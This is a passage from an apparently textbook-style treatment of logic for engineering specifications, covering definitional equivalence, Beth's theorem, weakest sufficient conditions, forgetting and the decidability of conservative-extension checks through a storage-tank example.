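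We can compare the storage tank theories by counting their models with a single moment. In the old theory, a hot tank must have high pressure and an open valve, which gives one model. A cold tank may have any combination of pressure and valve position, which gives four more, for a total of five. In the new theory with the "top or bottom" specification, the tank can be hot in three ways, with one model each, and there are again four models in which it is cold, for a total of seven. "Top only" gives eight, because if only the bottom is hot, the new world model still requires high pressure but the valve may be open or shut, which adds one model. "Top and bottom" gives nine, because the valve may then also be open or shut if only the top is hot. Since the four counts differ, no two of these theories are definitionally equivalent.

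This is not a fault in the translations, which are all faithful from the old theory to the new. A second sensor adds distinctions to the new vocabulary, so requiring definitional equivalence would forbid the change the engineers set out to make. Definitional equivalence is the right requirement when they only want to rephrase the specification, for instance to give temperatures in kelvin instead of °C.

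Equal counts prove nothing. Many theories have no finite models at all, and for those the test is silent.

### Arithmetic and finite sets

One such pair is the theory of natural numbers and the theory of finite sets. It is folklore among logicians that these are the same theory in different words. Kaye and Wong (2007), in *On Interpretations of Arithmetic and Set Theory*, found no satisfactory proof to cite and discovered that the claim depends on how one writes the axioms for sets.

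On one side is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has the usual rules for adding, multiplying and comparing natural numbers, and an induction axiom for every formula. On the other is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) with its axiom of infinity negated:

- Extensionality: sets with the same members are equal.
- Empty set, pairs, unions and power sets exist.
- Separation: for every formula, the members of a set that satisfy it form a set.
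- Replacement: if a formula assigns one thing to each member of a set, those things form a set.
- Foundation: every non-empty set has a member with which it shares no members.
- No infinity: no set contains the empty set ∅ and, for each member x, also x ∪ {x}.

Wilhelm Ackermann found in 1937 how to read numbers as sets. A number's members are the positions of the 1s in its binary form, counted from the right starting at 0. The number 5 is 101 in binary, with 1s at positions 0 and 2, so it stands for the set {0, 2}. Since 0 stands for ∅, 1 for {∅} and 2 for {{∅}}, this set is {∅, {{∅}}}. PA proves all the set axioms under this reading. In the other direction, the standard way to represent numbers as sets takes 0 as ∅, 1 as {∅}, 2 as {∅, {∅}} and so on, and the set theory above proves the axioms of PA for these sets. The theories are therefore mutually interpretable.

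These two interpretations are not inverse to each other, because the second uses only some of the sets as numbers. Kaye and Wong replace the second with one that gives every set x a number p(x), the sum of 2^p(y) over all members y of x. This exactly undoes Ackermann's reading. For example, {∅, {{∅}}} gets the number 2^0 + 2^2 = 5, and Ackermann's reading turns 5 back into {∅, {{∅}}}. But computing p(x) requires first computing p for the members of x, for their members, and so on. To show that this works for every set, Kaye and Wong need one more axiom, *transitive containment*: every set is a subset of a set that contains all the members of its own members.

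The axiom list above does not imply this. Kaye and Wong describe a model, due to Mancini, that starts from the ordinary finite sets and rearranges membership so that the only member of 0 is 1, the only member of 1 is 2, and so on forever. All the listed axioms hold in this model, but a set containing 0's members, their members and so on would have to be infinite.

PA, however, proves Ackermann's translation of transitive containment. For example, the set coded by 5 is contained in the transitive set coded by 7, which is 111 in binary and so has 0, 1 and 2 as its elements. In general, one less than a large enough power of 2 codes a suitable set. Since the axioms of the set theory do not imply transitive containment, Ackermann's interpretation is not faithful. It can't have an inverse either, because translating this theorem of PA back would prove transitive containment from those axioms.

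*Variations on a Visserian Theme* (Enayat 2017) reports a result by Enayat, Schmerl and Visser that PA and the set theory without transitive containment are not bi-interpretable, so no other pair of interpretations would have worked either. With the axiom of transitive containment added, Kaye and Wong's two translations are inverse to each other, so the theories are definitionally equivalent.

The missing axiom is easy to overlook. Enayat notes that some logicians, including a group in Prague, state foundation as a separate axiom for every formula instead of as a single axiom, which already implies transitive containment. Two authors can therefore both write "ZF with infinity negated" and mean different theories, only one of which is equivalent to arithmetic. Anyone who claims that two specifications are equivalent should include the axioms of both.

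### Same structure, different elements

Bi-interpretability and definitional equivalence are harder to separate. Friedman and Visser remark that natural pairs of theories that are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent are surprisingly difficult to find, and they construct one using weak set theories.

The axioms of the first theory are that there is an empty set and that, for any x and y, there is a set whose members are y and the members of x. Different sets may have the same members. The second theory divides everything into objects and classes. Classes with the same members are equal, every object has a class assigned to it, and every class is assigned to at least one object. To get from the second theory to the first, we keep only the objects and let the members of an object be the members of its class. To get back, we make the classes from a second copy of the sets, counting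 sets with the same members as one class. These interpretations form a bi-interpretation, but the second interpretation redefines equality.

Friedman and Visser show that the theories are not definitionally equivalent by using a model of the first theory in which exactly two sets have any given finite list of members. This model has a symmetry that swaps elements in pairs and fixes (leaves in place) only finitely many. If the theories were definitionally equivalent, the same elements would also form a model of the second theory with the same symmetry. In that model, each object p belongs to a class whose only members are p and the object the symmetry sends it to. The symmetry sends this class to one with the same members, and classes with the same members are equal, so the class is fixed. There are infinitely many such classes, which contradicts the fact that the symmetry fixes only finitely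 many elements.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this can't happen. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if both can code finite sequences of their elements and they have a bi-interpretation that represents each element by a single element and translates equality as equality. The coding is unnecessary if one of the two interpretations also keeps the whole domain. This can save work, because a bi-interpretation may be easier to find than two translations that are exact inverses of each other.

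Definitional equivalence has another limit for specifications with several sorts. Suppose one team has a sort Valve and a predicate Relief, and another has two sorts, ReliefValve and DrainValve. If there is at least one valve of each kind, the teams can describe the same facts. But a definition in the usual sense introduces a predicate or function, not a sort, so the theories are not definitionally equivalent. *Morita equivalence*, which the philosophers Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson brought into this discussion, also allows new sorts built from old ones. A new sort may consist of pairs of elements from old sorts, the disjoint union of two old sorts, the elements of an old sort that satisfy a formula, or equivalence classes of an old sort's elements. The second team can then define Valve as the union of its two sorts, and the first can use Relief to split Valve into ReliefValve and DrainValve.

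### Classical and relativistic kinematics

Lefever and Székely (2017), in *Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic*, used these tools on two theories of motion that physicists regard as rivals. They wrote both in the same vocabulary, with sorts for bodies and quantities, predicates for light signals and for inertial observers (observers who do not accelerate), and a relation that gives the coordinates at which an observer locates a body. The theories share axioms about numbers, straight-line motion and the events that observers see. They differ in these:

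| | Classical kinematics | Special relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Time | All observers measure the same time between two events. | No such axiom |
| Light | It has the same speed in every direction for at least one observer, who is at rest in the "ether", the medium once thought to carry light. | It has the same speed in every direction for every observer. |
| Observers | They can move at any finite speed. | They can move at any speed below that of light. |

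The translation from relativity to classical kinematics leaves light signals unchanged. "Inertial observer" becomes "inertial observer who moves through the ether more slowly than light". Coordinates become those a classical observer would obtain by radar.

For example, in units where the speed of light is 1, an observer moves through the ether at 0.6 and passes the origin at time 0. An event takes place at time 0, one unit ahead of the observer. A light signal must leave the observer at time −2.5 to reach the event, and its reflection returns at 0.625. The observer assumes that the signal took equally long each way, and so dates the event halfway between, at −0.9375, and puts it at a distance of half the total travel time, 1.5625. This method overstates distances perpendicular to the motion by a factor of 1.25. Multiplying all coordinates by 0.8 corrects this and gives the event a time of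 −0.75 and a distance of 1.25, as relativity prescribes.

Lefever and Székely prove that every axiom of special relativity becomes a theorem of classical kinematics under this translation. The translation preserves theorems but not simultaneity, speed or distance. The event in the example happens at time 0 in the classical description and at −0.75 in the relativistic one.

There is no interpretation in the other direction. Special relativity has a model in which a symmetry can take any observer to any other, and a translation would carry these symmetries over to the classical model built from it. But in a classical model, no symmetry can exchange two observers who move at different speeds relative to the ether. This result depends on translations having no parameters, as in Lefever and Székely's work. With a parameter, we can pick any relativistic observer, declare it to be at rest in the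 ether, and translate from there.

Lefever and Székely change both theories to make them equivalent. They add to special relativity a predicate E for a set of observers who are at rest relative to one another and serve as the ether. They remove from classical kinematics the observers who move at or above the speed of light. The radar translation and its inverse then form a definitional equivalence.

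The second change is unnecessary. Classical kinematics with the fast observers is definitionally equivalent to classical kinematics without them, because we can relabel a speed V as V/(1 + V), again with the speed of light set to 1. Every finite speed is then below 1, so an observer at three times the speed of light gets the speed 3/4, and we can undo the relabelling. Classical kinematics is therefore definitionally equivalent to special relativity with only the predicate E added.

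### Counting the concepts between two theories

Friend and colleagues, including Lefever and Székely, turn this into a *conceptual distance* between two theories, which is the smallest number of steps that leads from one to the other. Moving between definitionally equivalent theories takes no steps. Adding one predicate or relation takes one step, provided that the extension is conservative, and so does removing one.

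The distance between the two theories of motion is 1. It is greater than 0 because classical kinematics has no interpretation of the allowed kind in special relativity. One step is enough because adding E is conservative. In any model of special relativity, we can choose an observer and let E hold for every observer at rest relative to that one. Special relativity therefore has a faithful interpretation in classical kinematics.

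The distance can be any whole number. A theory with n predicates and no axioms has 2^n one-element models. Each new concept can at most double the number of such models, so this theory is n steps from the theory with no predicates.

But two theories can be a small distance apart and still differ a lot. Friend and colleagues also prove that if two theories have finite vocabularies and no one-element models, their distance in first-order logic is either at most 2 or infinite. This is because we can combine two relations, R and S, into one. The new relation has extra places for two elements. It agrees with R when these elements are equal and with S when they differ, so we can recover both. By this measure, adding fifty sensors to a plant could count as adding one concept. The distance of 1 between classical and relativistic kinematics is therefore less striking than the finding that the concept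 separating them is a state of absolute rest.

### Do equivalent theories have the same content?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether any of these relations captures what it means for two theories to have the same content. There is a good argument that one does. If each theory can define the other's terms, and translating a statement into the other theory and back always gives an equivalent statement, then whoever accepts one theory can express and prove whatever the other's supporters can. The theories then differ only in which terms they take as basic, as with < and ≤. In the 1970s Clark Glymour argued that theories with the same content must at least be intertranslatable in this way.

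Some philosophers who favour a formal standard find this one too strict. For Barrett and Halvorson, the difficulty is with sorts, and Morita equivalence addresses it. James Weatherall compares collections of models together with the maps between them. By that standard, Newton's theory of gravity as a force is equivalent to a later version in which gravity is spacetime curvature, at least on one natural understanding of Newton's theory. The answer depends on which Newtonian models we regard as describing the same situation.

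Critics such as Kevin Coffey make the more basic objection that whether two theories have the same content depends on what their terms refer to, which a formal relation ignores. For example, the tank specification Hot → Open is definitionally equivalent to Hot → ¬Open, although a controller built to the second would keep the valve shut whenever the tank is hot and could cause an explosion. Translating Open as ¬Open in both directions, with everything else unchanged, turns each axiom into the other, and the round trip turns Open into ¬¬Open, which is equivalent to Open.

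*Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2025) notes that it is easy to find bi-interpretable theories that contradict each other. Enayat calls a theory *tight* if no two different theories that extend it in its own vocabulary are bi-interpretable. Some strong theories are tight. Visser proved this for PA, and Enayat proved it for ZF. It follows that ZF is not bi-interpretable with its extension by the axiom of choice and the generalized continuum hypothesis (a statement about the sizes of infinite sets), because the two have different theorems, even though they are mutually interpretable. The theories in most engineering specifications are much too weak to be tight.

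A defender of formal standards can reply that two specifications must be equivalent to say the same thing, but that equivalence is not enough. Alternatively, the defender can fix the translation of some words in advance. If both teams can see the valve, Open has to translate as Open. If Hot also has to translate as Hot, the two tank specifications are clearly different.

In physics, it is harder to say which words should keep their meanings. Lefever and Székely find it odd that a theory with an upper speed limit is equivalent to one without, since the limit looks like an important physical difference. Requiring "speed" to keep its meaning would rule out that equivalence, but it would also rule out the radar translation, which changes speeds, distances and times too, and which most physicists would consider illuminating. Lefever and Székely point out that the radar translation rests on a physical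 procedure, whereas the relabelling of speeds does not. This difference plays no part in any of the formal standards.

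## What can be done when no exact translation exists?

So far the tank has gained a sensor. Suppose that it loses one instead. The old plant has separate sensors for the top and the bottom, and its safety specification is TopHot → Open. The engineers replace both with a single cheaper sensor that trips when either part is hot, so the new signature has only Hot, HighPressure and Open. A *bridge axiom* is a sentence that states how the old variables relate to the new ones. Here it is

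Hot ↔ (TopHot ∨ BottomHot).

This defines Hot in the old terms. To translate the specification exactly, the engineers need the reverse, a sentence about Hot equivalent to TopHot → Open. We can prove that no such sentence exists.

### Proving that there is no exact translation

Two models with a single moment each show that no sentence of the new signature is equivalent to TopHot → Open. In both, the pressure is high and the valve is shut, but only the top is hot in the first and only the bottom is hot in the second. The bridge axiom makes Hot true in both, so the models agree on every symbol of the new signature and therefore on every sentence. But TopHot → Open is false in the first model and true in the second.

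This is *Padoa's method*, named after the logician Alessandro Padoa. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) illustrates it with people's heights. If we know who is taller than whom, we know who is tallest, but the converse fails. In a group of three, swapping the heights of the two shorter people changes "taller than" but not "tallest", so no formula about "tallest" can define "taller than".

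Both models have to satisfy the old world model as well as the bridge axiom. Suppose the old world model also contained BottomHot → TopHot, because heat rises and the bottom never gets hot alone. This added axiom would exclude the model in which only the bottom is hot. Hot would then be equivalent to TopHot, and Hot → Open would be an exact translation. Before giving up on a translation, the engineers should check whether the world model omits something they know about the plant.

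### What Beth's theorem guarantees

In first-order logic, whenever a symbol has no exact translation into a smaller vocabulary, there is a pair of models that proves this by Padoa's method. A theory *implicitly defines* a symbol in terms of a smaller vocabulary if any two of its models that have the same elements and agree on the vocabulary also agree on the symbol. It *explicitly defines* the symbol if it implies that the symbol is equivalent to some formula in the vocabulary. *Beth's definability theorem* is that, in first-order logic, a theory explicitly defines every symbol it implicitly defines.

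The theorem concerns single symbols, but we can apply it to a whole specification by giving the specification a name. We add a symbol Z that takes no arguments, with the axiom

Z ↔ ∀t (TopHot(t) → Open(t)).

An exact translation of the specification is then an explicit definition of Z in the new vocabulary. By Beth's theorem, either such a definition exists or there are two models with the same interpretation of the new vocabulary but different interpretations of Z.

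The proof also gives a way to find the translation. We make a second copy T′ of the theory T in which every old symbol has a new name, such as TopHot′, while Hot, HighPressure and Open stay the same. If T implicitly defines Z, then T and T′ together imply Z → Z′, so T ∧ Z implies T′ → Z′. A Craig interpolant between these two formulas uses only the shared symbols and is the translation we want. For example, with BottomHot → TopHot in the world model, Hot → Open is an interpolant.

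The guarantee depends on including infinite models. It fails if we consider only finite ones, which matters in practice. Ten Cate and Comer give the example of binary trees in which all leaves are equally far from the root. If we order the nodes, a first-order sentence can state that this distance is even by describing a path that alternates between first and second children. The answer is the same whichever order we choose, so it depends only on the tree. Yet no first-order sentence about the tree alone is true in exactly those finite trees where the distance is even.

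Beth's theorem also fails in some logics that combine "every" with "always". *Deciding the Existence of Interpolants and Definitions in First-Order Modal Logic* (Kurucz, Wolter and Zakharyaschev, 2023) adapts an example by Kit Fine, in which the people in power are "replaceable" if at some time none of them is in power. Who is in power at each time determines whether this is true, and a few axioms can fix the meaning of "replaceable", but no formula of the logic about who is in power defines it. Richer languages avoid this failure, but no algorithm can decide what follows from what in them. The tank sentences avoid the problem because they treat moments as ordinary things that "every" ranges over, which keeps them in first-order logic.

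### The closest sentences on either side

When no exact translation exists, the engineers can look for the closest sentences that are weaker or stronger than the original. Fangzhen Lin defined both for propositional logic in 2000, and *Computing Strongest Necessary and Weakest Sufficient Conditions of First-Order Formulas* (Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, 2001) extended the definitions to first-order logic. Let T be the background theory, φ the old specification and ψ a sentence in the new vocabulary.

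- ψ is a *necessary condition* of φ if T implies φ → ψ. It is the *strongest* one if, given T, it implies every other necessary condition.
- ψ is a *sufficient condition* of φ if T implies ψ → φ. It is the *weakest* one if, given T, every other sufficient condition implies it.

Doherty and colleagues give a formula for each. The strongest necessary condition is "for some values of the old variables, T and φ", and the weakest sufficient condition is "for all values of the old variables, if T then φ". With yes-or-no variables at a single moment, we can work these out by trying every combination of values. We take the bridge axiom as T and leave out the pressure because it makes no difference here.

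| TopHot | BottomHot | T ∧ φ becomes | T → φ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | Hot ∧ Open | Hot → Open |
| true | false | Hot ∧ Open | Hot → Open |
| false | true | Hot | true |
| false | false | ¬Hot | true |

We get the strongest necessary condition by joining the entries of the T ∧ φ column with "or". Since they include both Hot and ¬Hot, the result is always true and rules nothing out. We get the weakest sufficient condition by joining the entries of the T → φ column with "and", which gives Hot → Open. The same results hold for the full specification with "at every moment" in front.

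Listing the eight possible states shows how much stricter Hot → Open is than the original.

| Top | Bottom | Valve | TopHot → Open | Hot → Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | hot | open | allowed | allowed |
| hot | hot | shut | forbidden | forbidden |
| hot | cold | open | allowed | allowed |
| hot | cold | shut | forbidden | forbidden |
| cold | hot | open | allowed | allowed |
| cold | hot | shut | allowed | forbidden |
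| cold | cold | open | allowed | allowed |
| cold | cold | shut | allowed | allowed |

The original forbids two states, and the safe translation forbids three. No safe translation into the new vocabulary can forbid fewer, because the three states with a hot tank and a shut valve all have the same description in that vocabulary. Any sentence written in it must forbid all three or none.

### Which side to err on

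The translation of a safety specification should use the sufficient condition. Any controller that satisfies Hot → Open also satisfies TopHot → Open, so the original guarantee still holds. A controller that satisfies only a necessary condition may violate the original specification, and in this example the strongest necessary condition would let the valve stay shut forever.

*Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary Conditions* (Doherty and Szałas, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for a production process with a broken temperature sensor. One rule requires low or medium pressure when the temperature is medium, and another requires low pressure when the temperature is high. Removing the temperature from these rules by taking the strongest necessary condition leaves no restriction on the pressure. The weakest sufficient condition is to keep the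 pressure low, which satisfies both rules whatever the temperature is.

For some purposes the necessary condition is the better choice. Doherty and colleagues imagine an agent querying a database for everything that is High and Silny, the Polish word for "strong". The database has no term for Silny, but the agent knows that whatever is Silny is also Sound. The best available query is for everything that is High and Sound, which returns all the items the agent is looking for but may also return some that are not Silny.

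Translations of the world model's axioms should also err towards the necessary condition, because axioms are assumptions, and a proof that assumes too much can't be relied on. If the old world model contained only TopHot → HighPressure, the new one could not safely contain Hot → HighPressure, because the old axiom doesn't cover the case where only the bottom is hot. If the old model also contained BottomHot → HighPressure, the two axioms together would imply Hot → HighPressure. The strongest necessary condition of each axiom alone is trivially true, so engineers have to translate the axioms of a world model together. They can translate requirements separately, because the weakest sufficient condition of several requirements is the conjunction of their individual ones.

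The old sensor tripped somewhere between 88 and 92 °C, so the strongest necessary condition is that the valve opens above 92 °C, and the weakest sufficient condition is that it opens above 88 °C.

### What the extra restriction costs

With the merged sensor, the extra restriction wastes gas when only the bottom is hot. A different sensor can make it waste far more. Suppose the replacement trips only when both parts are hot, so that the bridge axiom is Hot ↔ (TopHot ∧ BottomHot). The top may now be hot while Hot is false, so the weakest sufficient condition is Open, which means the valve must never shut. The strongest necessary condition is Hot → Open, which was the safe choice for the merged sensor but is unsafe for this one.

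Requirements can also conflict after translation. In the example of the sensor that trips when either part is hot, the old specification might have had a second rule, Open → TopHot, to save gas. A controller could satisfy both original rules by opening the valve exactly when the top was hot. The weakest sufficient condition of the gas rule is ¬Open, because the top might be cold whatever the new sensor reads. Together with Hot → Open, this implies that the tank is never hot, which the controller cannot ensure.

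The engineers can resolve this by treating the two rules differently. If they replace the gas rule with its strongest necessary condition, Open → Hot, and keep Hot → Open for safety, the valve opens exactly when the new sensor trips. This wastes some gas but loses no protection. The calculation can't determine which rule to relax, because that depends on which one matters more.

With numerical variables, we can measure how inexact the translation is. Suppose the old rule is to open the valve when the top is above 360 K, the top and bottom both stay between 280 K and 400 K, and the new instrument reports only their average. Whenever the top is above 360 K, the average is above 320 K, because the bottom is at least 280 K. The weakest sufficient condition is therefore the rule that opens the valve whenever the average exceeds 320 K. The strongest necessary condition is the same rule with a threshold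 of 380 K, since above that average the top must be hotter than 360 K even if the bottom is at 400 K. Between 320 K and 380 K, the average does not determine whether the old rule applied, and the safe rule, with the 320 K threshold, opens the valve throughout this 60 K range.

### Forgetting symbols

Lin and Raymond Reiter introduced a more general operation, called *forgetting*, in 1994. To forget a yes-or-no variable, we write one copy of the theory with the variable replaced by "true" and another with it replaced by "false", then join the two with "or". The result is a *uniform interpolant*, which is the strongest consequence of a theory that we can state in a given smaller vocabulary. It implies every other consequence of the theory that uses only that vocabulary.

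For example, the other team's warning light had the axioms Hot → Warning and Warning → HighPressure. Replacing Warning with "true" reduces them to HighPressure, and replacing it with "false" reduces them to ¬Hot. Joining these results with "or" gives Hot → HighPressure, which is the old world model, confirming that the light adds nothing to it. The same test works in general because an extension is conservative for proofs exactly when the original theory is a uniform interpolant of the extension for the original vocabulary, as Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025) point out in a survey of interpolation in knowledge representation.

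We can forget a symbol by deleting it from the text only after we have rewritten the theory as a list of alternatives joined by "or", and this may make the theory exponentially longer. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter, 2025) shows why the rewriting is needed with an example that we can state for the tank as (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) ∧ ¬TopHot. If we delete BottomHot from this formula, we get the contradiction TopHot ∧ ¬TopHot, but the correct result is ¬TopHot.

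Trying every combination of truth values is exponential in the number of variables to be forgotten, so forgetting ten variables takes 1,024 copies of the theory. Ackermann's lemma is often quicker. If a theory contains Hot → Warning, and Warning otherwise occurs only to the left of arrows, we can replace those other occurrences with Hot. This turns Warning → HighPressure into Hot → HighPressure in one step. The lemma also works for predicates in first-order logic, where there is no finite list of combinations to try.

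Forgetting gives necessary conditions, but we can obtain the sufficient ones by negating twice. We describe how the old specification could be violated, forget the old variables, and forbid whatever remains. For the tank:

1. The violation is TopHot ∧ ¬Open, together with the bridge axiom.
2. Forgetting TopHot and BottomHot leaves Hot ∧ ¬Open.
3. The negation of this is Hot → Open.

Doherty and Szałas also define a dual operation, *weak forgetting*, which joins the versions with "and" instead of "or" and so gives a sufficient condition directly. Here the bridge axiom must be an assumption, as in T → φ. If we instead add it to the specification and apply weak forgetting to both together, we get "false", because no reading of the new sensor satisfies the bridge axiom for all values of the old ones.

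### When the result can't be written down

In propositional logic, a uniform interpolant always exists. One also exists for first-order theories with only one-place predicates and no functions, according to *Interpolation with Automated First-Order Reasoning* (2025). This covers all the tank sentences of the form "at every moment". For numerical requirements such as the one about the average temperature, *On Symbol Elimination and Uniform Interpolation in Theory Extensions* (2025) notes that linear arithmetic over the real numbers has quantifier-free uniform interpolants.

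Engineers often write requirements in a temporal logic such as CTL, which can state that something holds in all possible futures or in some. *On Sufficient and Necessary Conditions in Bounded CTL* (Feng, Acar et al., 2020) considers a car maker that stops producing sports cars and has to remove them from its specification without disturbing the rest. The paper proves that the result of such a removal, called forgetting, is always expressible if formulas have a bounded length, because it is then enough to consider finitely many systems. But these systems may have up to n·8ⁿ states for formulas of length n, which is more than ten billion for n = 10.

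In full first-order logic, a uniform interpolant may not exist. Ten Cate and Comer give the example of a linear order with no first or last element. If we apply this to moments and forget "earlier than", we can still conclude that there are at least two moments, at least three, and so on. No single sentence without "earlier than" both follows from the original and implies all of these. *Towards Quantifier-Free Interpolation in Array Languages with Unbounded Data Specifications* (2026) shows that uniform interpolation also fails for a logic of arrays. Kurucz and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a uniform interpolant exists, even for first-order sentences with only two variables.

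Jung and colleagues give a very small example in a description logic, which we can restate for a plant with several tanks:

- Every supply tank is pressurised.
- Every pressurised tank has a pipe to a pressurised tank.

If we forget "pressurised", it still follows that every supply tank has a pipe to some tank, that this can be a tank with a pipe to another, and so on for chains of any length. No finite list of sentences in the remaining vocabulary captures exactly this. Their survey describes four ways to deal with such cases:

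- **Keep the symbol.** The new vocabulary retains "pressurised". This is often the simplest solution, and for the merged sensor it would mean keeping the sensor at the top.
- **Stop at a fixed depth.** We list the consequences for chains of up to, say, five pipes, if longer ones don't matter.
- **Use a richer language.** With a *greatest fixpoint* operator, we can state in one sentence that every supply tank starts an endless chain of pipes. But such operators are hard for users to read, and the standard web ontology language does not support them.
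- **Add an auxiliary symbol.** We introduce a new predicate D and state that every supply tank is D and that every D tank has a pipe to a D tank. Here D plays the same part as "pressurised" did, so we have avoided the infinite list by bringing the forgotten symbol back under another name.

Several programs automate this work, including LETHE and FAME for description logics. Both use fixpoints or auxiliary symbols when there is no ordinary solution. LETHE may return a fixpoint even when a simpler answer exists, and FAME can't handle every input. Both can process fairly large ontologies, but the worst case is impractical. Jung and colleagues describe a family of small ontologies, built around a binary counter, whose uniform interpolants need at least 2^(2^(2^n)) statements. For n = 3 that is 2^256, or about 10^77.

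We can safely stop at a fixed depth for a requirement if we apply the cutoff to the description of its violations. Leaving out some consequences makes that description broader, so it may cover harmless states but can't miss a real violation. Forbidding everything it covers gives a sufficient condition that may be stricter than necessary. If we instead cut short the list of the requirement's own consequences, we get a necessary condition, which a controller could meet while violating the original requirement.

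## How much of the checking can a machine do?

A machine can do most of the work of showing that a translation loses nothing. Showing that it adds nothing is much harder, and for full first-order logic no program can do it in every case. Engineers can often avoid this problem by using a weaker logic, or by allowing only kinds of additions that have already been proved safe.

### Why "nothing added" is harder

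Checking "nothing lost" means proving one obligation for each axiom of the old theory. By the completeness theorem, each true obligation has a proof, and a program that tries all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find it. Real provers use much better search methods, but they can succeed only because these proofs exist. If an obligation is false, the search may never end, but a second program that looks for small countermodels will often show that it is false.

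"Nothing added" has a different form:

for every old sentence φ, if the new theory proves τ(φ), then the old theory proves φ.

A program can't check all the sentences φ, but it could look for a counterexample, which is a sentence that the old theory does not prove but whose translation the new theory does. Searching through proofs can turn up a proof of the translation in the new theory, but it can never confirm that the old theory has no proof of the original sentence.

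Two special cases show that no cleverer method can help in general:

- **No new symbols.** Suppose the old theory has no axioms, and we add a single axiom φ in the old vocabulary. This adds nothing exactly when φ is already a theorem of logic. A program that recognised every addition would therefore recognise every non-theorem. Together with the search for proofs, it would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which Church and Turing proved impossible in 1936.
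- **Nothing to start from.** If the old specification is empty, with no sorts or symbols, its only sentences amount to "true" and "false". An extension then adds something only if it proves "false". So a specification is consistent exactly when it is a conservative extension of the empty one, as Roggenbach and Schröder, in *Towards Trustworthy Specifications I*, point out. A program that recognised every conservative extension would recognise every consistent specification. Since φ is a non-theorem exactly when ¬φ is consistent, this program would also recognise every non-theorem.

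In first-order logic, then, a search can't find every "yes" or every "no". It also can't find every "no" for the model version of conservativity.

If both theories have finitely many symbols and axioms, a program can search for a retraction by going through all possible maps back to the old theory and all possible proofs of their obligations. It will eventually find a retraction if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, even though the translation may still be conservative.

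### The tank as a Boolean formula

In propositional logic, where every variable is true or false, a program can always decide both questions. The tank sentences concern one moment at a time, so we can treat them as propositional and check them at a single moment. If every state the old theory allows extends to one that the new theory allows, we can extend a whole record moment by moment.

With Hot as "top or bottom", the check for additions is the formula

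∀Hot ∀HighPressure ∀Open [ *old* → ∃TopHot ∃BottomHot ( *reading* ∧ *new* ) ],

where

- *old* is (Hot → HighPressure) ∧ (Hot → Open),
- *reading* is Hot ↔ (TopHot ∨ BottomHot),
- *new* is (TopHot → HighPressure) ∧ (BottomHot → HighPressure) ∧ ((TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open).

Here ∀ and ∃ range over the two truth values. The formula is true exactly when, for every state that the old theory allows, we can choose values for the two new sensors that satisfy the new theory. It is true because we can give both sensors the value of Hot in each of the five allowed states.

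If we add the axiom that neither part of the tank is ever hot, the formula becomes false. A solver can then find a counterexample, the state with a hot tank, high pressure and an open valve. Negating the description of this state gives a sentence that the new theory has added, ¬(Hot ∧ HighPressure ∧ Open).

The formula is harder to check than an ordinary proof obligation because it has two levels, an outer "for all" and an inner "there is". A counterexample to an ordinary obligation is a state that makes it false, which is quick to check. For the two-level formula, a counterexample is an old state that no choice of new values fits, and checking that is itself a search. The first kind of problem is in the class coNP and the second is in Π₂ᵖ, which complexity theorists believe to be harder. With fifty old variables there are about 10^15 old states, each with its own inner search, although a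 good solver does not try most of them.

### How solvers cope in practice

Kontchakov, Ryzhikov and colleagues tested this approach in *Checking DL-Lite modularity with QBF solvers*, using ontologies in DL-Lite, a family of description logics for describing databases. QBF solvers are programs that evaluate Boolean formulas with "for all" and "there is". Because DL-Lite also has relations between objects, such as "teaches", the paper checks one kind of object at a time, along with a few other kinds that must exist because of its relations, rather than one state at a time. The number of kinds needed is at most one more than the number of relations, which keeps the formula finite and fairly short.

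Kontchakov and colleagues used 828 test cases, with enlarged ontologies of 74 to 198 axioms. Quaffle, one of the three solvers, decided all of them. The hardest case in which the enlarged ontology added a new consequence took Quaffle 33 seconds, and the hardest in which it added none took 224 seconds, although the ontologies were about the same size. The researchers suggest that the first needed only a counterexample, while the second required a search of the whole space.

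They also tested a stricter requirement, *query conservativity*, under which the answers to database queries must stay the same whatever data someone enters. Their example is a university ontology with these rules:

- Academics teach exactly one module. Only academics and research staff teach or write.
- Research staff work on projects, and an academic or a visitor manages each project.
- No visitor is a member of the research staff.

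Now suppose someone adds the rule that every visitor writes at least two things. No new DL-Lite rule about teaching follows. But suppose the data also show that Ann teaches two modules, and we ask whether anyone teaches exactly one. Ann can't be an academic, so she is research staff and works on a project, which has a manager. The manager is either an academic or a visitor, and the new rule makes a visitor a writer and therefore an academic. So the manager is an academic and teaches exactly one module. Without the new rule, the manager could have been a visitor who taught nothing.

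In first-order logic, the proof version would have caught the addition, because "if someone teaches two modules, someone teaches exactly one" is a single sentence about teaching, but DL-Lite can't express that sentence. Engineers who combine a specification with plant logs should therefore take the data into account when they test for additions.

Query conservativity is in the same complexity class as the ordinary check, but it was far harder in practice. The formulas had up to 153,482 clauses, compared with about 18,300 for the ordinary check. Quaffle solved no cases within 300 seconds. 2clsQ did reasonably well on the cases with an addition but solved none of those without one. sKizzo solved about 80% of the cases without an addition, with up to 70 minutes for each, but very few of the others. These are old solvers on a Pentium 4, so the times are a poor guide to what is possible today.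 The difference between finding an addition and ruling one out is more likely to persist.

### Where the check becomes undecidable

As logics become more expressive, a machine soon can no longer do the check. The table uses results from Kontchakov and colleagues, Kurucz and colleagues, and Jung, Lutz and colleagues (*Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments*, 2017). "Nothing added" refers to the proof version, with old sentences from the same logic.

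| Logic | Nothing lost | Nothing added |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | decidable (coNP) | decidable (Π₂ᵖ-complete) |
| DL-Lite with "and", "or" and "not" | decidable | decidable (Π₂ᵖ-complete; coNP-complete for simpler versions) |
| Many modal and description logics | decidable | decidable, but some need doubly exponential time |
| First-order logic, guarded and with two variables | decidable | decidable (2ExpTime-complete) |
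| First-order logic with two variables | decidable | undecidable |
| Guarded first-order logic | decidable | undecidable, even with three variables |
| First-order modal logics S5 and K, with one variable | decidable | undecidable |
| Full first-order logic | a search finds every true obligation | a search can miss either answer |

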